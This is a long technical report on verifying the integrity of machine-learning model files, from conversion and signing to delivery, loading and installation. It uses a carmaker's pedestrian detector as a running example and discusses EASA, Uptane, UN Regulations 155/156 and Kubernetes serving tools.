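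EASA treats the two files as different things that each need evidence. In its 2024 concept paper, the trained model is the result of training, and the inference model is the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Several objectives cover the step between them:

- IMP-01: the applicant sets requirements for the conversion, including how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's.
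- IMP-04: it identifies every conversion, checks the effect on the model, and identifies the software tools and hardware needed to perform it.
- IMP-06: it verifies that the conversion has not harmed the properties the model is supposed to have.
- IMP-08 to IMP-10: it measures the inference model's performance on the test data, and checks its stability and its robustness in adverse conditions.
- IMP-11: it tests the inference model on the target hardware, and then as part of the wider system with its sensors.

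In IMP-04, EASA asks for much of the information that the 198 repositories lacked. It also lists reproducibility among its configuration management principles (CM-01), but none of these objectives requires the applicant to re-derive the inference model bit for bit.

EASA allows a change of arithmetic, such as a move to fixed-point numbers, as part of the conversion if the model's behaviour stays within the tolerances in IMP-01. A change that affects behaviour or performance has to go back to the learning process. An average can hide such a change. Suppose the 8-bit detector misses 300 pedestrians in the test images that the 32-bit version found, and finds 250 that the 32-bit version missed. Out of 100,500 pedestrians, that raises the miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points, but the safety case would have a serious problem if most of the 300 were in wheelchairs. The carmaker should set separate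 tolerances for the groups and conditions that matter, and have someone review the detections that changed.

### Confidence in the converter

A converter can also introduce errors by accident, and safety standards have rules for tools that can do this. For aircraft, DO-330, the companion to DO-178C, covers tool qualification, which means gathering evidence that a tool works correctly for a particular use. Developers have to qualify a tool if they use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity without checking its output. A converter falls in the strictest category because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. In that category, the required tool qualification level runs from TQL-1, the most demanding, for level A software to TQL-4 for level D.

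Aircraft developers seldom qualify ordinary compilers, because they test the compiled program. They could treat a model converter the same way by running all the tests on the inference model it produces.

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result in clause 11 of Part 8. The carmaker considers whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or fail to reveal one, and how likely someone is to notice. These two answers set a tool confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3, and a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A converter can introduce errors, so its level depends on how well later checks would catch them.

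The carmaker might argue that testing every engine on 100,000 images justifies TCL1. I expect a careful assessor would object, because a faulty kernel might fail only on extreme values, such as those from a camera facing a low sun, and the test images may contain very few of these.

NVIDIA is developing tools that could help with this. Its *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* describes a checker that validates the kernels the compiler generates. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a planned "reference checker" will go further by running each compiled kernel on the target board with boundary test cases, comparing the outputs with an independent calculation on an ordinary processor, and naming the layer if the difference is too large. This would suit the low-sun problem better than more road images. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 11.0.0* documentation describes a separate tool that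 checks whether a file is a valid engine, but a valid engine can still contain the wrong model.

The same release notes say that a TensorRT program reports the wrong version number during one part of the build, and NVIDIA advises users to get the version from another command. If a script copied the wrong number into a signed record, the signature would still verify, which is a reason to check the records as well.

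Re-deriving the file can't replace any of this, because a faulty converter will produce the same faulty file twice. But qualifying the converter doesn't show that anyone ran it on the signed weights.

### Four remedies

The carmaker can sign each derived file, sign a record of the conversion, re-derive the file, or test the deployed model afresh.

| Remedy | What it shows about the engine in the car | What it can miss |
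|---|---|---|
| Sign every derived file | Nobody has changed the engine since the carmaker signed it | An engine built from the wrong weights |
| Sign a record of the conversion | Which weights, tools and settings the signer says produced it | A mistake or a lie in the record |
| Re-derive the file | The recorded inputs and steps produce exactly these bytes | Faults in the converter or the released weights |
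| Test the deployed model afresh | How well this engine detects pedestrians in the test images | Rare faults and hidden triggers that the tests don't reach |

Signing the engine takes almost no effort and is worth doing for security. NVIDIA compares loading an engine from an untrusted source to running an untrusted program, since the file contains compiled code. It recommends building engines on a trusted machine and sending them over a signed, integrity-checked channel. Signing works best when the developer of a model also converts it. For example, IBM's *gguf* automatically converts, tests and publishes its own Granite models, so IBM is well placed to vouch for the results. If an outside company does the conversion, its signature shows only where the engine came from.

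A signed record connects the engine to the released weights. For PD-5.1 it might contain (simplified, with shortened digests):

```
output        pd51.engine           SHA-256 e60b...
weights       weights.safetensors   SHA-256 b815...
calibration   scales.json           SHA-256 40fd...
recipe        formats.json          SHA-256 9a27...
timing cache  pd51.cache            SHA-256 d3c6...
tools         quantizer, TensorRT and compiler versions
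settings      all build options, contraction off
hardware      processor and GPU used for the build
```

Existing formats can record how a model was quantized and compiled, but they don't require it. Liu and Tsai note that SLSA's general fields could hold the calibration file and build settings, and suggest a version for quantization that makes them mandatory. Sharif's draft records a digest of the conversion tool, which identifies the exact program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on another kind of machine.

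Re-derivation is most useful when the carmaker has reason to doubt the record, for instance because a supplier did the conversion. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a transparency log, so that most users need not repeat the work. That suits a public model with thousands of users. For the detector, it would be enough for the carmaker or its assessor to repeat the conversion once on a machine the supplier doesn't control.

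If the carmaker could choose only one remedy, it should test the deployed model, because the claims in the safety case are about what the car detects. The test report has to identify the compiled engine exactly. *MemVanta* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, "same model" is too vague once several conversions exist, and recommends checking the file's digest before running a benchmark.

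The other remedies take little enough work to be practical. A carmaker that does its own conversions should test each engine on the car's hardware, sign it together with the record, and keep the timing cache. If the conversion happens elsewhere, the carmaker should ask for re-derivation. A compiler update would then require a new engine, a new record and new tests, even if the released weights and their signature stayed the same. The carmaker could skip the tests only if the new engine had the same digest as the old one.

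## Are signatures checked when models are downloaded and loaded?

Signing a model doesn't make it safer unless something checks the signature. Advocates of signing assume that users will check. CoSAI says users must check at each stage of using a model, and that hubs should also check what developers upload. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Maruseac tells users to "verify it every time you use it". The available evidence suggests that few users check signatures.

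Most of that evidence comes from large models on servers, but it matters to the carmaker too. The carmaker might rent servers to run a 140 GB model that searches the contractor's labels for missing boxes. If someone altered that model to overlook children, the carmaker would train its next detector on labels with children missing.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest, by signing the models in its NGC catalogue. CoSAI says all of them have been signed since March 2025, but NVIDIA's security documentation says only that the company has started signing models and aims to sign all of them eventually.

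NVIDIA's server software, NIM, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but users have to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to find the exact model version the server uses, download it separately, fetch the signature and certificate, and run the checking program. For its labelling model, the carmaker would have to download another 140 GB. The check would cover only this new copy, so the carmaker would still have to compare it with the one the server had loaded.

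IBM signs its Granite models and also leaves the checking to users. In a prototype that OpenSSF describes, Google's model hub, Kaggle, signs each model during upload under the uploader's account, then checks the signature and displays the result. This would save developers nearly all the work, but it would mean trusting the hub again. Because the hub would confirm the uploader's identity, an attacker who controlled the hub could sign in anyone's name, although the transparency log would contain an entry for each signature.

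Hugging Face lets developers sign Git commits. Each signature covers a change to the files, and one repository can mix signed and unsigned changes. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound. In October 2025, hanouticelina wrote an optional command for Hugging Face's download tool that compares local files with the hub's checksums. It would detect a damaged file, but an attacker who controlled the hub could change the checksums too.

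There seems to be no public count of how many other developers of popular open-weight models, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, sign their releases. Two Red Hat engineers, Ayushi and Sharma, say in *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) that AI models "almost never" get signed and verified, though this is a practitioners' impression, not a measurement.

### Package registries

Signature checks vary across ordinary software. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora have signed their packages for decades, and their installers accept only packages that the distribution built. Registries for programming languages, such as PyPI for Python, accept uploads from anyone with an account, and their checks are less consistent.

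| Where the files come from | What has a signature | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Debian and Fedora | Packages the distribution builds | The installer |
| PyPI | Attestations from some projects | PyPI, at upload |
| RubyGems, older scheme | A few packages | The installer, if the user sets a trust policy |
| NVIDIA's NGC | NVIDIA's models since March 2025 | The user, by hand |
| Hugging Face | Some commits, and a few models such as IBM's | The user, by hand |

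PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, in which an automated job logs in with short-lived credentials, and that over 20% of the year's uploads were made this way. Trusted publishing makes attestations easy to produce, but these figures don't measure how many people check an attestation before installing a package.

Attestations can still help when nobody checks them at installation. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes the widely used YOLO object detectors. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and investigators could tell it apart from the first because it had no attestations.

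Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what makes developers sign packages. Nearly all packages on Maven, the main Java registry, had signatures because Maven requires them. Signing on PyPI fell when the registry put less emphasis on it, and news of major attacks had no visible effect on signing in any of the four registries. Requiring signatures did not guarantee good ones, as only 68.5% of Maven's were sound. Docker Hub, which provides a dedicated signing tool, had no bad signatures.

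Model hubs would therefore probably achieve more by requiring signatures and providing good tools than by warning developers about attacks. They could also refuse attestations they cannot verify, as PyPI (2024) does. PyPI had found that neither it nor its users could verify many of the older signatures it had accepted.

### Changes after the check

A file can pass its check and then change before the program loads it. Suppose the carmaker's server checks the labelling model at 9:00 and loads it from disk at 9:10. Anyone who can write to that disk has ten minutes to alter the weights, and the log will still show a successful check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

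*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how the gap arises on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Kubernetes starts programs in groups called pods, and the programs in a pod can share storage. A short setup program downloads the model to that storage and exits, then the main program loads it. Even if the setup program checks the model, another program in the pod could alter the files afterwards. If the main program crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes doesn't run the setup program again, so the main program reloads the files without a new check.

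### The Kubernetes study

KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, by default downloads a model each time a pod starts, without checking the model's digest or signature. In a July 2026 study, Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, compared this with two methods that package the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for programs.

The test files were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of language models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. They were mostly random bytes, with a very small working model added so the server could answer a request. All tests ran on one cloud machine with 32 GB of memory. Kliukovkin repeated each test ten times, or five times for the largest file, and reported the median.

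Delivering the 140 GB file as an image took about twice as long the first time as an ordinary download. But the machine kept the image, so later pods could answer a request within 12 to 16 seconds, while every new pod took about 40 minutes with ordinary downloads.

Kliukovkin then measured the cost of adding a SHA-256 check to an ordinary download:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
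| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time. Hashing the 140 GB file afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the file did not fit in memory and the program had to read it all from disk again. The second pass ran at about 118 MB a second, close to the disk's limit of 131 MB a second, so a faster hash function would hardly have helped.

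Kliukovkin concludes that servers should hash during the download. This makes sense if the carmaker trusts the machine and distrusts the hub or the network. It does not detect later changes on the disk, which hashing again just before loading could catch. The carmaker might accept 20 extra minutes for a labelling job that runs all week, but not for a service that must add servers within seconds. The study did not time the signature check itself, which can involve contacting Sigstore's servers.

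Kliukovkin also reports that NVIDIA signs its models but that enforcement on the serving side "remains manual". This finding comes from a review of available tools rather than a survey of companies, some of which may have built their own checks.

### Refusing unsigned models

Kliukovkin has proposed building a signature check into KServe's setup program. In its strict mode, a pod would not start if the signature was missing or wrong, or if the checking program crashed. A missing signature must count as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The policy would also name the expected model and, where possible, its version, so that an attacker could not substitute another model signed by the same company. A second mode, which Kliukovkin recommends for a limited period while companies switch over, would only record a warning. KServe's developers were still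 reviewing the proposal when the study came out.

A separate tool already does something similar. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an operator, a program that watches for new pods and acts on them before they start:

1. An engineer writes a rule giving the location of the model and its signature, and the expected signer.
2. The engineer adds a label to each pod that uses the model.
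3. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the operator adds a setup program that checks the signature.
4. If the check fails, the main program never starts.

The operator checks only pods that have the label, although Sigstore says it ensures that "only verified models are ever executed". If an engineer forgets the line that adds the label, the pod runs unchecked and no error message appears. To prevent this, the carmaker would need another rule that refuses unlabelled pods. Ayushi and Sharma combine the operator with Kyverno, a policy tool, to block programs that refer to unsigned models.

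Sigstore described the operator as alpha software. According to Kliukovkin, Red Hat has since included the operator in a product, but it checks only files already in storage and does not account for how KServe downloads them. Ayushi and Sharma add that verification still fails for quantized models and for models merged with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. It would also fail for the carmaker's compiled engines.

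Kubernetes can also inspect a pod's description before creating the pod, a step called admission control. This works well when a model comes as a container image, because the description can contain the image's digest, though Kliukovkin notes that existing tools need extra configuration to find it. Admission control is not enough for an ordinary download, because Kubernetes approves the pod before the model's bytes arrive.

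### How long hashing takes

Hashing 140 GB takes about 7 minutes at 330 MB a second, the slowest processor speed in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, and 2 minutes and 20 seconds at 1 GB a second. The time for the detector's 25 MB file is negligible.

The delay matters more to companies that start large models often. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to hash a model after it reaches the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), just before use. This leaves little time between the check and use, and it also works when the weights go from storage to the GPU without passing through the main processor.

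Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate GPU thread. The threads hash their blocks in parallel, then combine the digests in pairs until only the root of a Merkle tree remains. The fastest version reads each layer where it sits in memory and needs only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB of GPT2-XL.

Gan and Ghodsi report speedups of up to 269 times when hashing models with SHA-3, another approved hash function. The speedup was smaller with SHA-256, between 1.1 and 30 times on the same GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. It reached 52 times on a faster GPU. The baseline was also weak because it hashed the model sequentially on a 64-core processor. Splitting the work among the cores would have narrowed the difference.

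The reported 180-fold speedup for datasets covers only the time-critical part of the process. The whole process of loading, checking and preparing the data ran up to 27 times faster for a set of small images and up to 10 times faster for text. Sentry hashes an image's pixels, not its compressed file. If the carmaker stores its images as lossy JPEGs, it would have to compute the digests from the decoded pixels and ensure that every later decoder produced exactly the same pixels.

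Sentry's model digest also differs from the SHA-256 file digests in an OMS manifest, so NVIDIA's existing signatures would not work with Sentry. Developers would have to sign the new kind of digest.

Spoczynski and Melara say their GPU framework of October 2025, written for Intel chips, cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They describe the gains in much more general terms than Gan and Ghodsi. Their figures for ordinary processors also vary. They give "several minutes" for one 100 GB model, but their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB implies 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

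Their sample code also brings back the gap the design is meant to close. It reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then opens the file again to load the weights. Someone who replaced the file between the two reads could get an altered model past the check. Loading the same bytes that were hashed would prevent this.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Encryption can make a check harder to skip. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is meant for developers who want customers to run a model on their own machines without being able to copy it. The process works as follows:

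1. The developer encrypts the weights. The developer and whoever looks after the key sign a manifest that lists the approved server software and the hardware evidence they require.
2. A server asks for the key, and a key broker replies with a challenge that works only once.
3. The server's processor, and its GPU if the manifest requires this, produces signed evidence that covers the challenge, the software now running and a temporary public key.
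4. If everything matches the manifest, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this server can read it.

The server must renew its permission regularly, and stop and erase the key if it lapses. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the manifest can also refer to an OMS signature, which ties the encrypted weights to their publisher.

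In the public demonstration, the broker released a key to approved software and refused it to modified software. But the demonstration used synthetic evidence, a placeholder key and no protected hardware, and it loaded no weights. All 91 public tests pass, but they don't cover the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

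The design could make some checks unavoidable, because a server without the key cannot use the encrypted model. However, it mainly protects the developer's secrets. Someone who controlled the carmaker's labelling servers could ignore the encrypted model and run an altered, unencrypted one in its place. The carmaker would notice only if its other systems checked which model produced the responses they received. Pogorelec adds that the broker cannot distinguish a genuine hardware key from one an attacker has extracted from a chip.

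### Figures that would settle the question

Someone could fairly easily publish a count of how many of the 200 most-downloaded models have a valid signature from the developer's known identity. *PyPI now supports digital attestations* gave a similar count for Python packages in November 2024, reporting that 20 of the top 360 had attestations, and pointed readers to a public counter.

Measuring how many users check signatures is harder, because Sigstore's log records signing but not checking, and people can check a signature offline without leaving a trace. Companies that run models could report how often, when they start a model, a program checks its signature against a named signer and would refuse to load the model if the check failed. Researchers could also, with permission from a sample of companies, replace a model with a harmlessly altered copy and count how many servers refuse to load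 it. If 90% of popular models had signatures but only 2% of the servers refused the altered copy, signing would protect very few users.

The carmaker can run the same test on its labelling servers after every software update. Every server should reject the altered copy, including one that has just restarted after a crash.

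## How cars and aircraft verify the models they install

A car's software has to accept or reject its pedestrian-detection model on its own, because there is no engineer on board and the driver expects to leave within seconds of pressing the start button. Rejecting the model switches off a safety function. By contrast, when a labelling server refuses to load a model, an engineer can investigate while the other servers keep running.

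Carmakers already have good ways to check firmware, the software built into a device. Most of these methods also work for model weights, but only if engineers deliberately include the weights in the checks.

### Secure boot, stage by stage

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). In a secure boot, each program that runs at start-up checks the signature of the next one before starting it. In the camera computer of the example car, the sequence might be:

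1. The processor runs a short program that the chip maker fixed permanently in its memory. This program checks the signature of the bootloader, using a public key whose digest the factory burned into one-time fuses on the chip.
2. The bootloader checks the operating system and starts it.
3. The operating system checks the camera program and starts it.
4. The camera program opens `pd51.engine` and loads the detector.

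If an attacker alters the bootloader, the operating system or the camera program, a signature check will fail. But step 4 has no check. The operating system treats the engine as a data file, like a map or a song, and the camera program loads whatever it finds under the engine's filename. Anyone who can write to the data storage could replace the detector, and secure boot would still succeed.

ECUs often keep their secret keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a protected area of the chip that other software can use but not read. Two older designs influenced the modules in today's cars. A group of German carmakers published the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE) in 2009. It uses a small set of 128-bit AES keys and computes message authentication codes (MACs), which resemble signatures except that the same secret key creates and checks them. EVITA, a European research project that ended in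 2011, described three sizes of module. The full version has dedicated hardware for elliptic-curve signatures, the medium lacks it, and the light is for sensors and actuators.

SHE cannot check a public-key signature. On an ECU that has only SHE, the main processor can check the carmaker's signature once, during installation, and store a MAC for SHE to check at every start. This is fast, but malicious software that controlled the processor during installation could obtain a valid MAC for a doctored file.

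### Bringing the detector into the signed chain

The carmaker could close the gap at step 4 in several ways:

- Put the engine in the same signed, read-only system image as the camera program. Linux has a feature for this, dm-verity, which builds a Merkle tree over storage blocks of 4 KB and checks each block when a program reads it. The 25 MB engine would take up about 6,100 blocks.
- Write the engine's digest into the signed camera program, which then accepts only that engine. Every new detector needs a new camera program.
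- Sign a separate manifest that lists the engine, its settings files and the software versions it works with. The detector can then change independently, but the camera program also needs a counter in the HSM that only goes up, so that it can reject old manifests.

The single system image leaves the fewest opportunities for mistakes, because nobody has to remember to add a check to the camera program. With the other two methods, the program must also hash the same bytes it loads.

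An ordinary processor hashing 330 MB a second takes 76 milliseconds to hash the 25 MB engine. A slow automotive chip hashing 50 MB a second would take half a second. That is acceptable in a parked car, but if a voltage dip restarts the camera computer while the car is moving at 50 km/h, the car travels another 7 metres during the check. A 4 GB model would take 12 seconds even at 330 MB a second. A carmaker using a model that large would need either a chip with hashing hardware or a way to start the car with simpler functions while the check runs.

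### Uptane's two repositories

Secure boot protects software already in the car, while Uptane, an open standard for vehicle software updates, protects new software on its way there. Uptane is now a Linux Foundation project, and its latest version, 2.1.0, came out in June 2023. Its designers assumed that attackers would break into some part of the update system, and tried to make sure that one break-in would not be enough to control a car.

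The carmaker runs two repositories. The Image repository holds the approved files, along with signed metadata that gives each file's name, size and hashes. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so they can keep the signing keys offline. The Director repository sends each car instructions on what to install. It looks up the car's ECUs in a database and signs new instructions for every request, so its keys have to be online, where they are easier to steal.

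Each repository divides signing among four roles:

- Root lists the public keys for all the roles and can revoke them.
- Targets signs the details of each file. On the Image repository, this role can let a supplier sign the files for its own ECUs.
- Snapshot signs a list of the current version numbers of all the Targets metadata.
- Timestamp signs a short statement of which Snapshot is the latest.

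In the car, a Primary ECU downloads updates and passes them to the other ECUs, called Secondaries. The Primary must perform full verification by checking the signed metadata from both repositories and confirming that the file's length and hashes match in both. An attacker who steals only the Director's keys cannot install a tampered detector, because the Image repository has no matching entry.

Some Secondaries are too slow for full verification, so Uptane lets them perform partial verification. They check the time and the Director's Targets metadata, and ignore the Image repository. According to Uptane's deployment advice, an attacker with the Director's Targets key and access to the car's internal network could make these Secondaries install malicious software. They also have no truly secure way to stop trusting a stolen key. A camera computer that can run a neural network is fast enough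 for full verification, so the carmaker has no good reason to accept partial verification for the detector.

| Attack | What it could mean for the detector | Uptane's defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The car reinstalls PD-4.0 | Version numbers on metadata and a release counter for each file | The release counter is recommended, not required |
| Freeze | The car keeps receiving old signed instructions and never learns of a fix | Metadata expires, and the ECU has a secure source of time | An attacker can still block updates altogether |
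| Mix-and-match | The new detector runs with old brake software | Snapshot metadata, and a Director that works out which files belong together | A stolen Director key could order an untested combination of genuine files |

The release counter is important even though it is optional. Suppose an attacker steals the Director's keys and signs new instructions to install PD-4.0. The instructions have a new version number, and the Image repository may still list PD-4.0 as a genuine file, so the two repositories' records match. The car can then reject the old detector only because its release counter is lower than the installed version's.

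Protection against freeze attacks depends on the clock, because an attacker who sets it back can make expired instructions look current. Setting it forward makes valid instructions look expired. Uptane advises against using GPS as the secure time source because attackers can imitate civilian GPS signals.

### Sending PD-5.2 to the cars

Suppose the carmaker trains PD-5.2 to detect pedestrians better at dusk. PD-5.2 gives slightly lower confidence scores than PD-5.1, so it needs version 7.4 of the brake software, which brakes at a score of 50% instead of the 60% required by version 7.3. Most cars already have 7.4 and need only the new detector.

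The Director's instructions can list each ECU only once, which makes it awkward to send the camera program and the detector as separate files. The carmaker could instead treat everything on the camera computer as one image and send a delta, a file that contains only the changed parts. The update would then go as follows:

1. The carmaker tests the new image with brake software 7.4 on both generations of the car's chip. It signs the metadata for each image, including a higher release counter and the hardware it fits, and uploads both to the Image repository.
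2. The car's Primary sends a list of installed software. Each ECU signs its own entry, which includes the hash of its current image.
3. The Director checks the list against its database. If the car still has brake software 7.3, it adds 7.4 to the instructions.
4. The Primary performs full verification and passes the files on.
5. The camera computer checks the metadata and confirms that the image fits its hardware, so an engine compiled for the other chip cannot get through. It applies the delta in spare storage and should then hash the whole rebuilt image, because a correct delta applied to a damaged old image gives a damaged new one.
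6. When the car is parked, the computer switches to the new image and sends back a signed report with its hash.

An attacker on the car's internal network could let the detector update through and block the brake software update. Uptane lists this as a threat, but its installation steps apply to each ECU separately. The camera program should therefore check the brake controller's software version before using PD-5.2, and keep using PD-5.1 if that version is 7.3.

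Camera calibration also needs a separate check, because each car stores the exact height and angle of its own camera and the carmaker cannot put these numbers in a signed release for every car. If a garage replaces a windscreen and leaves the camera pointing one degree too high, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from the right place. Before switching to the new detector, the camera program should confirm that someone has recalibrated the camera since its last repair and that the detector can use the stored values.

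Uptane does not protect against malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the carmaker's build system, so if the carmaker signed the wrong weights, Uptane would deliver them to every car.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

In countries that have adopted them, UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates both apply to updates. A carmaker needs approval under both before it can sell a type of car they cover.

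UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) incorporates changes up to Supplement 3, in force since 10 January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists a proposal for Supplement 4 that was still under informal review in May 2026. Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that carmakers must consider, including forged updates, stolen signing keys and attacks that restore old software. The required responses include secure update procedures and secure key storage, for example in HSMs. The annex doesn't mention secure boot.

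The threat in Annex 5 closest to altered weights is the falsification of parameters for a car's key functions, such as brake data. The annex lists access control as the response, which does not stop someone who already has access. But the regulation also requires a thorough risk assessment and proportionate protection, so an assessor could reasonably ask what would happen if someone replaced the engine file.

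Regulation 156 clearly covers weights, because its original text (UN, 2021) defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". Carmakers must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates well enough to "reasonably prevent" tampering, and must record "integrity validation data" for each version of the relevant software. This data can be a hash, but a simple checksum such as a CRC could also satisfy the record-keeping rule.

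The same text requires carmakers to assess whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle after an update. With a retrained detector, they almost never will. Carmakers must also confirm that an update is compatible with each car's last known configuration. If the update needs skilled work afterwards, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can proceed only with a skilled person present or in control. If PD-5.2 needed a new camera calibration, for example, it could not install overnight in a driveway without such a person.

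Regulation 156 identifies approved software by an RXSWIN, a number that represents all the software relevant to approval under one regulation. Inspectors can read it through the car's diagnostic port. But under the 2021 text, the number has to change only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. PD-5.1 and PD-5.2 could therefore share an RXSWIN, and an inspector would need the detector's digest to tell which one a car had.

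These provisions changed on 4 June 2026, when a set of amendments became binding (UN, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) identifies them as the 01 series, which updates the rules on RXSWINs. Under the interpretation in a working-group paper summarised in the same source, the new series requires an RXSWIN for every approval assessed during an update to cars already on the road, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system. A further 2026 proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), would add software identification to the separate regulations for braking and steering, including Regulation 152 on automatic emergency braking.

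The closest voluntary standard is ISO 24089, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. It covers the company's processes, its update servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. Companies following the standard are expected to protect packages and check that they suit the target vehicles, but can choose which cryptography to use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft UN guidance from April 2026, which describes itself as non-mandatory, refers to the 2023 edition of the standard.

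### Aircraft software parts

Airlines usually install aircraft software on the ground, through a maintenance process that treats each package as a part with its own part number. The industry standard ARINC 665 defines the format of these packages, called loads. Each load has a header file that lists the part number, the compatible hardware, and the load's other files with a CRC for each. A 32-bit CRC covers the whole load. A load can contain data as well as programs, so the runway sign classifier's weights could be in a separate load from its program.

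After the transfer, the aircraft computer recalculates the CRC and rejects a damaged load. A mechanic then compares the installed part numbers with the approved list for that aircraft. These checks work well against broken transfers and mix-ups but not against deliberate tampering. Later versions of ARINC 665 allow stronger check values, including SHA-256, but without a signature they do not stop an attacker who can rewrite the header.

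ARINC 835 gives guidance on digitally signing software loads. The supplier signs the load, and the airline's ground system or the aircraft's loading equipment checks the signature. In many aircraft, the computer that runs the software is too old to check signatures and relies on the CRC. It would be better for a new computer that runs a neural network to check the signature itself, since that also covers the last step of the transfer.

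### Memory faults and tampering

Radiation or a worn memory cell can flip a bit in a stored weight without any tampering, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In the 8-bit detector, flipping the top bit of the stored number 52 turns it into −76, so a weight of 0.52 becomes −0.76.

Error-correcting codes (ECC) deal with most of these faults. A common version stores 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of data, which adds about 3 MB for the detector. The memory can then repair any single flipped bit in a group and detect any two. But if an attacker writes a new weight in the ordinary way, the memory calculates new check bits to match, so ECC doesn't detect the change.

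A hash would detect both a flipped bit and a weight changed by an attacker, but it cannot repair either. A check at start-up also misses any bit that flips while the car is being driven, so the camera computer needs error-correcting code (ECC) in its working memory as well as the start-up signature check.

When a hash is wrong, the storage's error reports help identify the cause. If the storage also reports an error it could not correct, the likely cause is a failing chip. If it reports no errors, some program probably wrote those bytes, which points to tampering, a software bug or an interrupted update.

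### What the car should do when a check fails

A security engineer would refuse a file that fails its check, but a safety engineer will object that a car without emergency braking may hit someone. If one wrong byte can disable emergency braking, an attacker who cannot forge a signature can still cause harm by damaging the file, and a worn memory cell could do the same by accident.

As a compromise, SHE allows the ECU to start even if its boot software fails the check, but the module can lock selected keys. The ECU can then no longer authenticate its messages, so a brake controller that requires authentication will ignore them. This suits the camera computer, because the brake controller can work without its input, but it is less suitable for the brake controller itself.

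The UN's 2021 text requires that a car be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, meaning a mode without unreasonable risk, if a wireless update fails or is interrupted. The rule does not cover a stored file that fails its check months later, so the carmaker has to plan for that case itself.

| Response | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Load the previous version | A second, signed copy is in separate storage | It may have a known fault, or not work with the current brake software |
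| Reduce the function | Radar can take over part of the job, or a driver is in control | The driver may not notice the warning |
| Stop safely | The car is parked, or can reach a safe place | Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous |

In a car with a driver, the camera computer should first read the file again, then try a second copy of PD-5.1, then the previous version. If none passes, it should leave the detector off, warn the driver and let the car brake on radar alone. Running the rejected file with a warning light is worse, because a doctored detector might make the car brake hard for no reason on a motorway.

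A driverless car has nobody to take over, so if the check fails while the car is parked, the car should stay parked. If the computer restarts on the road, the car needs a second computer that is already running and can stop the car safely, since even a successful check takes time.

Keeping a previous version conflicts with protection against rollback, because the release counter blocks old detectors. The carmaker can avoid the conflict by having the car raise its counter only after the new version has started and passed its self-tests. If PD-5.2 proves faulty a month later, the carmaker can release the PD-5.1 image again with a higher counter. The engine file and its digest stay the same, but the car accepts the file because the carmaker has signed a new authorization for it.

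## Can signing keys and identities last as long as the product?

Re-releasing PD-5.1 with a higher counter works only if the carmaker can still produce a signature the car accepts. This is easy a month after release. Twenty years later, the people who looked after the key may have retired, another company may own the brand, and attackers may be able to forge the kind of signature the car checks.

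Suppose the carmaker finalizes the design of its next camera chip in 2027 and builds the last car with it in 2034, and the last of those cars still in use goes to scrap in 2054. The intermediate dates in this example are also invented.

| When | Event | Needs the private key? | Needs an old signature to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The chip design fixes the signature algorithm | No | No |
| 2028–2034 | The factory installs software in new cars | Yes, for each release | Yes |
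| 2028–2054 | A car starts | No | Yes, sometimes one that is years old |
| 2028–2044 | The carmaker sends regular updates | Yes | Yes |
| 2041 | An accident investigator reads a training record from 2028 | No | Yes |
| 2046 | A garage fits a spare camera computer | Only if the spare needs approval for that car | Yes |
| 2049 | The carmaker has to fix a dangerous fault | Yes, after five years without use | Yes |
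| After 2054 | A court hears a claim about an old accident | No | Yes |

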